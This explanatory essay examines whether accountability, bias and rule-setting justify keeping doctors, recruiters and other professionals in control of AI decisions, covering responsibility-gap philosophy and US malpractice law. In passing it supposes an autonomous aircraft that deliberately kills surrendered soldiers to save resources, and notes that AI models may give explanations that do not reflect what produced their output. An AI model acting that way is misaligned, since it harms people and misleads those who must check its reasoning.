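# Accountability and bias as reasons to keep human professionals in control of AI decisions

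## What is the argument that human professionals must stay in control?

Doctors, lawyers, lenders and recruiters increasingly rely on AI systems that recommend decisions, and some of these systems can make the decisions outright. A common argument holds that human professionals must stay in control all the same, even where the systems perform better than they do. Laid out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

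1. Only humans can be held accountable for a decision.
2. Only human experts can detect and prevent bias.
3. Only human experts can set the rules for AI systems.
4. So humans must control AI decisions in professional work.

Few defenders state all four lines together. Most rely mainly on accountability and use the other two premises as support. Physicians' organisations have developed the argument in the most detail, but people also make it about lending, law and hiring. The terms are easiest to understand in a hiring case.

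### The terms, in a hiring case

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for a job in its accounts department. An AI tool ranks them, and a recruiter invites the top 20 applicants to interview. The firm that built the tool is its developer, and the company that uses it is its deployer. One applicant, a qualified accountant who took four years off to care for a parent, ranks 212th and is rejected.

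A party is accountable for a decision if it must explain the decision and others can make it bear the consequences. The explaining part, giving reasons to the people affected, is answerability. If the accountant writes to ask why she was turned down and someone at the company owes her a reason, that person is answerable to her. If a tribunal can also order the company to compensate her, the company is accountable in the full sense. The tool might print out a reason, but nobody can fine it or dismiss it. (The company can stop using it, which is a loss to the developer and none to the software.)

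Bias means systematically treating people of different groups differently when their relevant circumstances do not justify it. The tool is biased if it marks down every career break and most of the people with breaks are women who would do the job just as well. Coming 212th is not in itself evidence of bias, since 211 people may have been better suited to the job.

A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the system as it acts and can intervene. A recruiter who reads and signs off all 380 rejections is in the loop. If the tool sends the rejections itself while she watches the results and can halt or reverse them, she is on the loop. A recruiter who carefully reads the top 20 files and never opens the others is harder to classify, because she is in the loop for the people she invites but hardly involved in rejecting the rest.

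A licence, a duty to the client, and discipline by peers traditionally set a profession apart from other skilled work. A doctor cannot practise without a licence, must put the patient before the doctor's own income, and can lose the licence if a board made up largely of other doctors finds misconduct. The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, appealed to these features in a 2026 position paper on AI. The paper, as quoted by the medical reference service epocrates, describes a duty that "puts patient care above self-interest" and calls self-regulation a privilege that society grants.

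Software developers have nothing as strong. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze notes that computing's codes of ethics are thoughtful but hard to enforce. Recruiters mostly lack these features too. A recruiter usually needs no personal licence, and her client is the employer, so she owes the applicant at rank 212 much less than a doctor owes a patient. An argument built around the medical profession is therefore somewhat weaker when applied to hiring, where accountability rests mainly on the employer and on discrimination law.

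### From a training slide to the AMA framework

The best-known version of the accountability premise is a slide, reportedly from an internal IBM training course in 1979. It reads "A computer can never be held accountable", followed by the conclusion that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. In *A computer can never be held accountable*, Willison (2025) traces the image to a Twitter post of February 2017 by someone who later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched the collection several times without finding it. The attribution therefore rests on a photograph and one person's word, and nobody has shown that the slide ever expressed company policy.

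The slide's argument is missing a step. "A computer cannot be accountable" implies "a computer must not decide" only if whoever makes a decision must also be the one accountable for it. Goetze shows why accountability matters with the example of a rejected loan applicant, who can ask a human adviser for reasons, complain to a supervisor or a regulator, get an error corrected and perhaps see misconduct punished. The applicant can do none of this directly with a computer. A more accurate computer would not help, because even very accurate systems make some errors and someone should answer for them. Goetze proposes that the people who build and deploy the system take responsibility for what it does by explaining its decisions, apologising for its mistakes and repairing them, and replacing it if nobody can explain it. This remedy does not require a person in each decision, so one can accept the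 slide's premise without accepting its conclusion.

In medicine, the argument has developed along with the technology. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organisation, adopted its first AI policy in 2018. The AMA reported that Jesse Ehrenfeld, one of its board members, spoke at the time of combining AI with "an irreplaceable human clinician". The association still prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that the software's role is to assist.

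The fullest recent statement of this argument is the AMA's framework *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, published in August 2026. The framework accepts that physicians will hand over individual tasks but expects five responsibilities to stay with them: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and training the next generation. It places accountability under clinical judgment, as one of the things that patients will rely on physicians for and that "technology alone cannot" provide. The rule-setting premise appears in a weaker form, in which physicians "help define" where human oversight remains essential.

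The bias premise is the least explicit of the three in the framework, which asks physicians to make the use of AI equitable and to look out for unintended consequences. The ACP is more direct. According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), its position paper holds that AI cannot be accountable to patients, and that physicians, working with health systems, must identify and reduce algorithmic bias. But the argument depends on physicians having an ability that nobody else has, and a duty to look for bias doesn't show that only they can find it, or that they are good at finding it.

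### Parsons and Rodman

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School made a more careful case in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that they accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosing from written cases and health records. Their argument is about what happens after the diagnosis.

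Parsons and Rodman argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and that no choice is simply correct. Guidelines rest on trials, but real patients often differ from trial participants. They may have several illnesses at once, difficult circumstances at home, or goals that the trial never measured. So a good doctor often departs from the textbook answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation." Parsons and Rodman think this has to be the clinician, because a person who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose." They add that the clinician really owns a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in the outcome.

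The condition matters because it excludes doctors who merely sign off. The point about stakes is weaker, since having a stake in the outcome can distort a doctor's decision as well as improve it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. Following the tool may lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overruling it requires extra documentation and a written justification, and harms the patient if the tool was right. A doctor who will have to answer for the result therefore has a reason to order the biopsy even while believing the nodule is harmless.

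Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and colleagues (2026) took the opposite view in *JAMA* that August. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues that AI alone is likely to provide better care in cognitive tasks than physicians with or without AI, and that humans who step in to correct it are likely to make the results worse. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist whose firm carries the article's opening on its website. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine.

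That reply does not fully answer the article, which also lists treatment and the management of chronic disease among the tasks where AI rivals or outperforms doctors. The deeper disagreement is about how to judge prescribing. Emanuel and colleagues count prescribing that agrees with the guidelines as a success, while Parsons and Rodman consider such agreement the wrong measure for many patients. Neither side proposes that nobody should answer for mistakes, and the *JAMA* article calls for new approaches to liability. They disagree about whether the party that answers for mistakes must also make the decisions.

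### Three different conclusions

"Humans must control AI decisions" can mean at least three things:

- **A human must decide each case.** The recruiter reads every file and approves every rejection.
- **A human must be able to intervene.** The tool rejects people by itself, and the recruiter can stop it or reverse what it did.
- **Some human or organisation must answer for the system.** The company owes rejected applicants an explanation and pays if the ranking was unlawful, whether or not anyone looked at the files.

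The strongest demand is that a professional decide each case, which includes the power to intervene. This does not guarantee that anyone can answer properly for the decisions. A recruiter who approves 380 rejections in an afternoon has decided every case but may be unable to give a reason for any of them. Conversely, a company can answer fully for a tool that no employee supervises from hour to hour. Autonomous prescribing, in which software issues prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, would be a medical example if an organisation took responsibility for it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues also object that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors without giving patients a reliable failsafe.

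The AMA has called for all three within a few months. In June 2026 its delegates opposed letting AI replace physician review when health insurers decide whether to cover treatment, which amounts to asking that a human decide each case. The AMA also described AI as an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". Under its August framework, physicians would "intervene when technology fails" an individual patient. An October document, covered in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026), sets out which parties should bear responsibility for failures.

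The strongest demand may not be permanent. Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, reports on another AMA framework from October, on AI agents. The title implies that AI agents could one day have clinical authority if they earn it. Whyte's remark to Axios was also limited to the present: "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop."

### What the premises would have to establish

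If only humans can be accountable, then some human must answer for the ranking tool. (Companies complicate the premise, as do responsibility gaps, cases in which an automated system causes harm and no human can fairly be blamed.) But this doesn't mean a human must decide each case, unless nobody can properly answer for a decision they did not make themselves. As a general rule, that is false. Hospitals answer for their nurses, and the head of a hiring department answers for rejections that junior recruiters sent.

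Parsons and Rodman make a better version of the argument, that answering for a decision is worth less when the person who answers never weighed the case. This is plausible for a patient choosing between two risky treatments with a doctor she will see again, but much less so for 380 rejected applicants whom the recruiter will never meet.

For bias, the defender has to show that a person reviewing one case at a time can see it, that such review works better than testing the system over many cases, and that the person adds no more bias than she removes. The definition of bias makes the first hard to show. Suppose that 200 men and 200 women apply, equally qualified on the whole, that the tool's top 20 contains 15 men and 5 women, and that the next ten vacancies produce similar results. Any single file may look reasonable, and the bias shows only in the totals. On the third requirement, Goetze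 points out that biased systems have often learned from records of biased human decisions. The AMA itself wants regular audits of the AI tools that insurers use, in addition to physician review.

Reading the files still has some value, because a system can only use the kinds of information it was built to take in. Goetze gives the example of a student who could get a better loan offer if the form asked whether she was a student. The accountant's four years of caring may be a similar fact. A recruiter who reads her file might see that the gap means nothing. The recruiter would then have caught a fact the tool missed, but the tool may go on treating carers as a group the same way as before.

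Rule-setting is even further from case-by-case control, because people write the rules before the cases arrive. If experts decide that a career break should not count against an applicant, the tool can apply that rule to all 400 files without anyone reading them. A defender of case-by-case control would have to show that no rule written in advance could handle the cases well. Parsons and Rodman come close when they discuss patients who fall outside the trials, but even there a rule could send the unusual cases to a person and leave the rest to the system.

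The "only" in this premise also goes beyond what the physicians' organisations ask for. The AMA framework leaves the definition of value to patients, and the ACP paper, according to Psychiatric Times, wants patients on the teams that make decisions about fairness. In the US, it is also unclear who is responsible for setting the rules for medical AI, validating the models or paying when things go wrong, according to *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026).

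Some physicians want control over AI for a different reason. KevinMD's opinion piece *AI governance in health care* (2026) warns that doctors who do not design medical AI will end up working in systems designed by others, as they did after hospital mergers and the rise of insurers. That is a fair reason for doctors to want a say, but it concerns who holds power in medicine and does not establish who would write the best rules.

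## Can only a human being be held accountable?

The answer depends on what people want when they hold someone accountable. The accountant whom the hiring tool ranked 212th might want a reason, someone to blame, money for the job she lost, or a penalty that makes the company more careful next time. A person can meet all four demands. A company can clearly give a reason, pay compensation and bear a penalty, but it is less clear that it can take the blame. An AI system can only partly meet one demand, by giving a reason.

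| | A person | A company | An AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | Yes, though people sometimes misreport why they acted | Yes, through its staff and records | In part: it can produce an explanation, which may not match what caused the output |
| Deserving blame | Yes, with enough knowledge and control | Philosophers disagree | Probably not today |
| Paying compensation | Yes, up to what the person owns or has insured | Yes, within the same limits | No, because it owns nothing |
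| Undergoing sanction | Yes: fines, prison, loss of a licence | Yes: fines, loss of a licence | No: people can alter it or switch it off, but this is not a punishment |

Of the requirements for accountability, AI systems come closest to meeting the one for giving reasons. If the accountant asks a current language model why it ranked her low, it will produce a fluent answer, though the answer may not describe what produced the ranking. Recruiters also give tidy reasons for decisions they made on a hunch. But answering for a decision takes more than explaining it. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, the philosopher Daniel Tigard (2021) points out that holding someone responsible makes sense only if they can hear the complaint, understand it and respond appropriately. The accountant wants someone to reconsider her application, or at least to treat the next carer differently,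 and the tool cannot commit the company to either.

Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, argue that an agent deserves blame only if rules can motivate it and it is aware of its choices as its own. They hold that AI systems lack this awareness, so only humans can deserve blame. The same test would seem to excuse companies, which have no awareness beyond that of the people in them.

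Fines work on companies because managers and shareholders want to keep the money, and because other companies notice. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Corporate Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, quote Samir Chopra and Laurence White as saying that corporations take the punishment of other corporations very seriously. A developer can retrain a hiring tool or switch it off, but that is closer to repairing a machine than to fining its owner, and it does not make other hiring tools more careful.

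The premise that only humans can be accountable is false, because companies can also pay compensation and face sanctions. A defender can easily widen it to cover humans and the organisations they run. The wider premise is plausible for today's AI, and the change only slightly weakens the argument for human control.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Even so, there may be harms for which no human or company deserves the blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the argument that most later writers start from.

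The argument starts from the premise that it is fair to hold people responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives in light of them. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for the results as long as the machine works as its manual describes, because the operator can then predict what it will do. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is.

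A machine that learns while in use upsets this division because it changes its own rules after leaving the factory. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a business meeting, and someone loses a lot of money. Nobody in the building told the lift to do this. The manufacturer could not have predicted the wait and could have ruled it out only by removing the learning that made the system useful. Neither party had the foresight or control that fair blame requires. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody is responsible.

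The argument is weakest on prediction. The manufacturer could not foresee this particular wait, but it could foresee that a lift which learns by trial and error would sometimes make mistakes. Matthias dismisses this reply in a footnote, on the grounds that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But people are held responsible for statistical risks all the time. A drug company that knows one patient in ten thousand will react badly has to warn about it, even though it cannot know which patient it will be. Matthias himself allows that the lift maker might be responsible for failing to advertise the dangers. The gap is then limited to individual errors by systems whose makers and users took every reasonable care.

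Whether a system keeps learning while in use may also matter less than he supposed. A developer can train a hiring tool once and then freeze it, and the recruiter may still have no idea why it ranked the candidates as it did.

### Weapons, punishment and three other gaps

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow thinks that the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less fair it is to blame its programmers or the officer who sent it, since they did not control what it did, and nobody can punish a machine. Because he also holds that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes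 that armies should not use such weapons.

Much of this argument depends on Sparrow's claim that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. That seems too strong. If an officer puts a soldier he knows is murderous in charge of prisoners, the officer shares the blame for what the soldier does to them, even though the soldier acts freely. The officer in Sparrow's example is less to blame only if he had no reason to expect anything like the bombing.

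Sparrow also considers requiring a human operator to approve every use of lethal force. He accepts that this would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement eventually, because waiting for an operator would reduce the military advantages that led them to build the weapons. A lender with a backlog of applications has a similar but weaker reason to stop requiring human approval.

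Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), separates compensation from punishment. A victim who sues for negligence often has to show that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, which is difficult if the machine surprised everyone. Danaher thinks that lawmakers can deal with this through strict liability, through rules that make one party pay for another's acts, or through a public insurance fund. He is less hopeful about punishment. His argument runs roughly as follows:

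1. When someone comes to harm, people look for a culprit who deserves to suffer for it.
2. Robots will cause more and more harm.
3. Robots cannot deserve punishment, and their makers and programmers usually will not deserve it either, since that takes intent, recklessness or gross negligence.
4. So people will want to punish someone and will find nobody who deserves it.

Danaher supports the first step with experiments in which people punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and base the punishment much more on how blameworthy the offender seems than on what would deter or reform anyone. He describes a gap between people's desire to punish and what anyone deserves, and does not present it as an objection to robots. One could reply that people should give up that desire. But they may not, and people determined to find a culprit may settle on a scapegoat, for which a doctor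 whose signature is on every AI decision would be an easy choice.

Matthias, Sparrow and Danaher are mainly concerned with blame and punishment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI can create four separate gaps:

- A culpability gap, in which nobody fairly deserves blame, for example after a crash that no one involved in building, regulating or driving an automated car could have predicted.
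- A moral accountability gap, in which people cannot explain their own decisions to each other. A doctor may be unable to tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis, because the software that she relied on is opaque.
- A public accountability gap, in which citizens cannot get an explanation from the state. Discretion moves from the caseworker whom they could meet to programmers and private contractors whom they cannot.
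- An active responsibility gap, in which people who build or use AI do not see that preventing harm is their job, or are unable or unmotivated to do it. One example is a manager who sincerely believes that her product's effects on privacy are not her concern.

The doctor with the opaque software approves the diagnosis but still cannot give the patient a reason for it, so keeping her in the loop does not by itself close that gap. The gap in public accountability looks similar. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who could not or would not explain errors in the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. An official who signed each benefit decision would have known no more than the contractors were willing to tell her, so she would have needed a contract that obliged them to explain.

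Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that the culpability gap is older than AI. Bureaucracies and companies have long caused harms in which so many people played a small part that nobody was clearly at fault.

### Is there really a gap?

Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning as a dilemma. If someone can trace the harm to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If nobody can, and the machine is not the kind of thing that can be responsible, there is still no gap, because demanding a culprit is then illegitimate, as it would be after an earthquake.

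The earthquake half of the dilemma overlooks that a company chose to replace its recruiter with a ranking tool, whereas nobody chooses an earthquake. That choice removed a person who could have deserved blame, and the company may have known that it would. Whatever one calls the result, the accountant has lost something by it.

Tigard's more useful point is that responsibility is a flexible practice that people can adapt to new circumstances. Vallor and Vierkant's *Find the Gap* (2024) supports this by observing that people constantly act without full knowledge or control and hold each other responsible anyway. But Vallor and Vierkant think Tigard fails to explain what justifies the practice. Their own explanation is that holding people responsible helps make them more responsible. If that is right, it can make sense to hold a hospital responsible for a diagnostic error it could not have predicted,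 because the hospital will then test its next tool more carefully.

A more direct reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to use the system. A drunk driver may have little control when he crashes, but he had control when he decided to drink and drive. In the same way, a company that buys an unpredictable tool and never tests it has chosen that risk. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, says people can be responsible for what an AI system does because they operate it, authorise its use or design it. An owner who authorises a tool may be responsible for its decisions without having seen any of them. List does not think that unpredictability alone excuses manufacturers or operators.

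This reply covers careless deployment, but not the case of a hospital that tested its tool thoroughly, warned its patients and monitored the results, and whose tool still missed a tumour. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the philosophers Simpson and Müller accept that nobody is to blame in such cases and think this is tolerable. Bridges, too, occasionally collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. On this view, society owes it to people to reduce the total risk, minimise the risk to each individual and make failures as rare as the technology allows.

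Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this argument assumes what it needs to show. Engineers know what reasonable care for a bridge consists of, but lawyers are arguing about what it consists of for AI. The objection is fair, but it is a reason to write clearer standards rather than to have a doctor countersign every scan.

### Companies as a model for machines

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks this happened because the law focused on individual guilt and did not treat the company itself as a responsible agent.

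List argues that some organisations really are agents. They have something like beliefs and goals and act on them, and social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without assuming this. To be responsible, an agent must also be able to judge right from wrong and act on the judgment, have the information it needs, and control its choices. He thinks a well-organised company can meet these conditions. For example, if a customer raises a moral objection, the company's ethics committee can accept it and change what the company does. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), he used the same view to defend corporate liability, including criminal liability.

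List sees no reason in principle why an electronic agent could not be responsible if an agent made of people and procedures can be. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, whom Bhargava and Velasquez quote, goes further. He finds it unreasonable for criminal law to apply to companies but exempt AI systems, which he says simulate human attributes "much better than do abstract corporations".

List discusses a weakness in the comparison, which is that a company may be able to respond to moral reasons only because its members can, and an AI system has no members. He answers that it matters whether the whole responds to reasons, not how it does so. That may be right, but the argument then depends on whether someone can build such a machine, and he did not claim in 2021 that anyone had. Today's language models readily discuss moral objections, but this does not show that they reliably act on them.

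List's practical proposal is more cautious than his philosophy. Regulators would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system was itself fit to be responsible or a legal representative took full responsibility for it. Where neither is realistic, he suggests strict liability for owners or operators, so that nobody can avoid responsibility by saying "the algorithm did it". Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that requiring moral machines is too onerous. He adds that transferring liability works only because society already has justified rules for holding groups responsible. If so, AI may need no new kind of responsible party. Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024) describe a similar option, which would extend corporate criminal responsibility to harm that AI devices cause.

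### Electronic persons

In a 2017 report that List quotes, the European Parliament recommended that the European Commission explore creating a special legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

Legal personhood does not require a mind. A company is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An electronic person could hold a fund in the same way, and a victim could claim against the fund without first working out which of several firms was at fault.

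But someone would have to fund the electronic person, and lawmakers could make that party pay directly. The arrangement might even leave victims worse off. A developer could give the electronic person a small fund and let it go bankrupt after the first serious accident, much as a parent company can let a subsidiary fail. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticize the idea as legal solutionism, because changing who is legally liable does not tell engineers, managers or doctors how to behave differently.

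The most common objection is that people would use the machine's responsibility to escape their own. Verdicchio and Perin raise it, quoting a 2018 statement by a European ethics advisory group that moral responsibility cannot be "allocated or shifted" to autonomous technology. They warn that if AI systems counted as moral and legal agents, someone might argue that humans merely share responsibility with them, or even that no human is responsible for the harm the systems cause.

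A statute could guard against this by keeping the developer and the deployer liable alongside the electronic person, but making the AI a legal person would then serve very little purpose.

### The argument from dignity

Someone might accept that companies can explain, pay and suffer sanctions, and still feel that no machine should decide whether she goes to prison. Susienka defends this feeling in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026). She thinks a defendant or a seriously ill patient would lose something by having an AI system decide, even one that always reached the same conclusions as human experts.

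They would lose what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which everyone deserves simply as a human moral agent. To show it, the person deciding has to understand what the decision means for this particular person's life and make the decision their own. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. She argues that AI cannot do it, because AI has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. A doctor who merely reports the software's conclusion does not do it either. Susienka thinks the professionals lose something too. When a judge has to apply a harsh law to the person in front of her, she keeps asking whether the law is right, and she may stop asking if software applies it for her.

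Part of the argument is overstated. Susienka says that a patient deserves a judgment about her own case, that AI offers only statistics about similar people, and that probability reveals nothing about an individual. This would rule out a good deal of ordinary medicine, because a doctor who gives a patient a 60% chance of living five years is also relying on what happened to similar patients.

A stronger argument is that people should be able to change the mind of whoever decides about them. A defendant can tell a judge something that nobody anticipated, and the judge can see why it matters. Software might also take the new fact into account, but on Susienka's view it could not care about that fact, so the defendant would not have persuaded anyone.

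The best answer is to let people ask for a human decision without imposing one on them. Susienka argues for a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, with public debate settling which, and people can usually decline to use a right they hold. Suppose software finds a certain cancer in 95 of every 100 patients who have it, and doctors find it in 88. Some patients would still choose the doctor. But a patient who prefers the software is not degrading herself, and forcing the doctor's judgment on her would override her wishes in the name of respecting her. She may well want a doctor to explain the result and listen to her fears. In that conversation, the doctor could give her much of the recognition that Susienka cares about, even though software read the scan.

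Susienka would reply that explaining a decision is not the same as making it. This seems right about criminal sentences, which express a community's condemnation as well as setting a prison term, but it is less convincing about reading scans. Her argument also concerns professionals who have a particular relationship with the person affected, such as doctors and judges. A recruiter who rejects 380 strangers in an afternoon takes on little of the moral burden of each decision.

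Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because letting a machine choose can spare people a heavy burden when every option wrongs somebody. Whether handing over the choice is a relief or an evasion probably depends on whether the people affected agreed to it.

### The missing premise

If only humans and their organisations can answer for decisions, then one of them must answer for an AI system's decisions if anyone does. To conclude that a human must decide each case, one needs a further premise:

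> Nobody can properly answer for a decision unless a human decided that particular case.

A bank can be held accountable for a decision that no human made. Its fraud software may block a card payment before any employee has looked at it. If the software was wrong, the bank can tell the customer what happened, refund her costs and change the settings, and a regulator can fine the bank if it keeps happening. Hospitals that answer for their nurses do not refute the claim that accountability requires a human decision-maker, because a nurse is human and did decide.

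So the premise is false for compensation and sanctions, and mostly false for giving reasons. When the accountant complains, the company can have someone open her file, work out why the tool ranked her low and reconsider. This requires a tool that keeps usable records and someone with the authority to overrule it. If the tool is too opaque for that, the recruiter who approved the rejection could not have explained it either.

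The premise is most plausible for blame, since blaming someone for a wrong decision requires a person who knew enough and chose it. But someone who approves an AI's decision meets that condition only if they understand the case. Sparrow's objection to blaming the officer also applies to a doctor who signs off on a result she cannot check. It is also odd to keep people in a decision mainly so that someone can be at fault. Suppose doctors working alone make 20 fatal errors in 10,000 cases, five of them blameworthy, while a well-tested system makes ten and nobody is to blame for any. Insisting on the doctors so that someone can be blamed would lead to ten more deaths.

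Matthias considered case-by-case approval in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images. He wrote that the "trivial solution" would be for a human expert to verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejected this because the program was meant for places with no experienced pathologist, and because anyone who could supply an expert for every machine would not need the machine. The second reason is too sweeping, since checking a diagnosis might be quicker than making one, and a pathologist with the program might do better than either alone. But these are arguments about speed and accuracy, and they would need testing.

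The premise does hold where one person owes it to another to weigh their case, as when a judge sentences a defendant or a doctor helps a patient choose between two risky treatments. Nobody can properly answer for such a decision without having thought about the person it affects. But that requirement comes from dignity, and it would remain even if AI systems could explain themselves, pay compensation for their mistakes and suffer punishment.

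## Who answers today when a professional relies on AI and someone is harmed?

In the United States, the professional usually answers, along with the hospital or firm behind them. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, quotes Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that health care providers in most states are "the liable party" if something goes wrong with a patient, whether or not they use an AI tool. An AMA attorney described the prevailing view in Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*: "if a physician engages with AI, they are ultimately responsible for its outcomes."

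### Negligence and the double bind

Most claims against professionals are for negligence. A patient who sues her doctor has to prove that he owed her a duty of care, that he fell below the standard of care, that this failure caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss. The two sides rarely argue about the duty. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the same situation, and each side usually calls other doctors to testify about it. A wrong diagnosis doesn't by itself prove that the doctor fell below the standard, because competent doctors also get diagnoses wrong.

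A patient's lawyer can use AI advice against a doctor who followed it when it was wrong or overruled it when it was right. In the first case, the lawyer will argue that the doctor should have used his own judgment, and in the second, that he ignored a warning on his screen. In a policy brief on state legislation, the AMA acknowledged both risks by raising the question of what liability physicians face for the "use or non-use" of AI tools.

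Courts are supposed to judge whether a decision was reasonable when the doctor made it, so a doctor who overrode an AI tool with good grounds to distrust it was not negligent merely because the tool turned out to be right. Doctors already face the same problem when they disagree with a colleague's second opinion, but a colleague can explain her reasons and discuss the case. A diagnostic tool may give only a score, which stays in the patient's record where a jury can see it.

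Experiments with mock jurors suggest that accepting an AI system's advice can protect a doctor from blame more than rejecting it does. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave about 2,000 US adults a story in which a doctor gets AI advice on a drug dose, chooses a dose, and the patient is harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection.

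Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran a radiology version in 2025. Participants read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 50% sided with the patient if the AI had also missed the bleed, and about 73% did if the AI had caught it. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were about 64% and 79%. Participants sided with the patient almost as often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist as when the radiologist had used no AI. Telling participants how often the AI's alarms were false helped the radiologist, at least in the brain bleed case.

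These participants answered alone and online, while real jurors hear experts and argue with each other. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. But like the endocrinologist with the harmless-looking thyroid nodule, a doctor who takes the results seriously has a reason to order another test whenever the tool flags a problem.

Avoiding AI altogether may not stay legally safe either. According to an article reposted by the blog Ethical Psychology, progress in reducing diagnostic errors has been slow, so not adopting new tools "at some point may itself become malpractice". US law has a precedent for this. In 1932 the judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

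Courts usually give more weight to common practice in medicine than Hand gave it among tug owners, so a doctor probably won't be liable for not using an AI tool until many colleagues use it. How soon that happens depends on the tool. Pennic (2026), in *AMA Survey*, reports that 81% of US physicians now use AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023. But the average physician has only 2.3 uses for it, and 70% see it as a way to automate the tasks that contribute to burnout, so much of this use may be for paperwork.

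### A missed cancer

Suppose a woman has a chest scan. An AI tool marks it as clear, the radiologist agrees, and the hospital sends her home. Fourteen months later, another doctor finds lung cancer that has spread, looks back at the first scan and sees a small nodule. She can sue the radiologist, the hospital and the tool's developer, but she has to prove something different against each.

To claim against the radiologist, she needs an expert to testify that a competent radiologist would have seen the nodule. The defence will reply that the nodule is obvious only in hindsight. She must also prove causation. If prompt treatment would have given her a 60% chance of survival and she now has 15%, she can show that she would probably have survived. If prompt treatment would have given her only a 40% chance, she would probably have died anyway, and under the traditional rule she gets nothing. Many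 US states now allow some compensation for the lost chance. The radiologist can point out that the tool agreed with him, but this is not a complete defence because reading the scan was his job.

If the hospital employs the radiologist, it is liable for his negligence even if it did nothing wrong itself. But many US radiologists are independent contractors, in which case the patient may have to show that the hospital was careless. For example, it may never have tested the tool on its own scanners, given radiologists enough time per scan, or acted on complaints that the tool missed small nodules. The evidence is in the hospital's files, so she may need a court order to see it.

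The developer is the hardest to sue successfully. The usual route is product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. US courts developed these rules for physical goods and have often hesitated to apply them to software. Even if a court applies them, one missed nodule does not prove a defect, since every diagnostic tool misses some. In many states the patient would have to describe a safer design that the developer could reasonably have used, which means paying experts to study an opaque model. The developer can also argue that it warned the hospital about the tool's limits, or that the radiologist would have missed the nodule without the tool.

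Stanford HAI (2024) analysed 51 cases of physical injury involving AI or other software. The claims generally concerned defects in software for managing care or resources, doctors' use of software when making care decisions, or malfunctioning software in medical devices. It concluded that until the law evolves, patients may struggle to bring product liability claims against developers, "let alone win" them.

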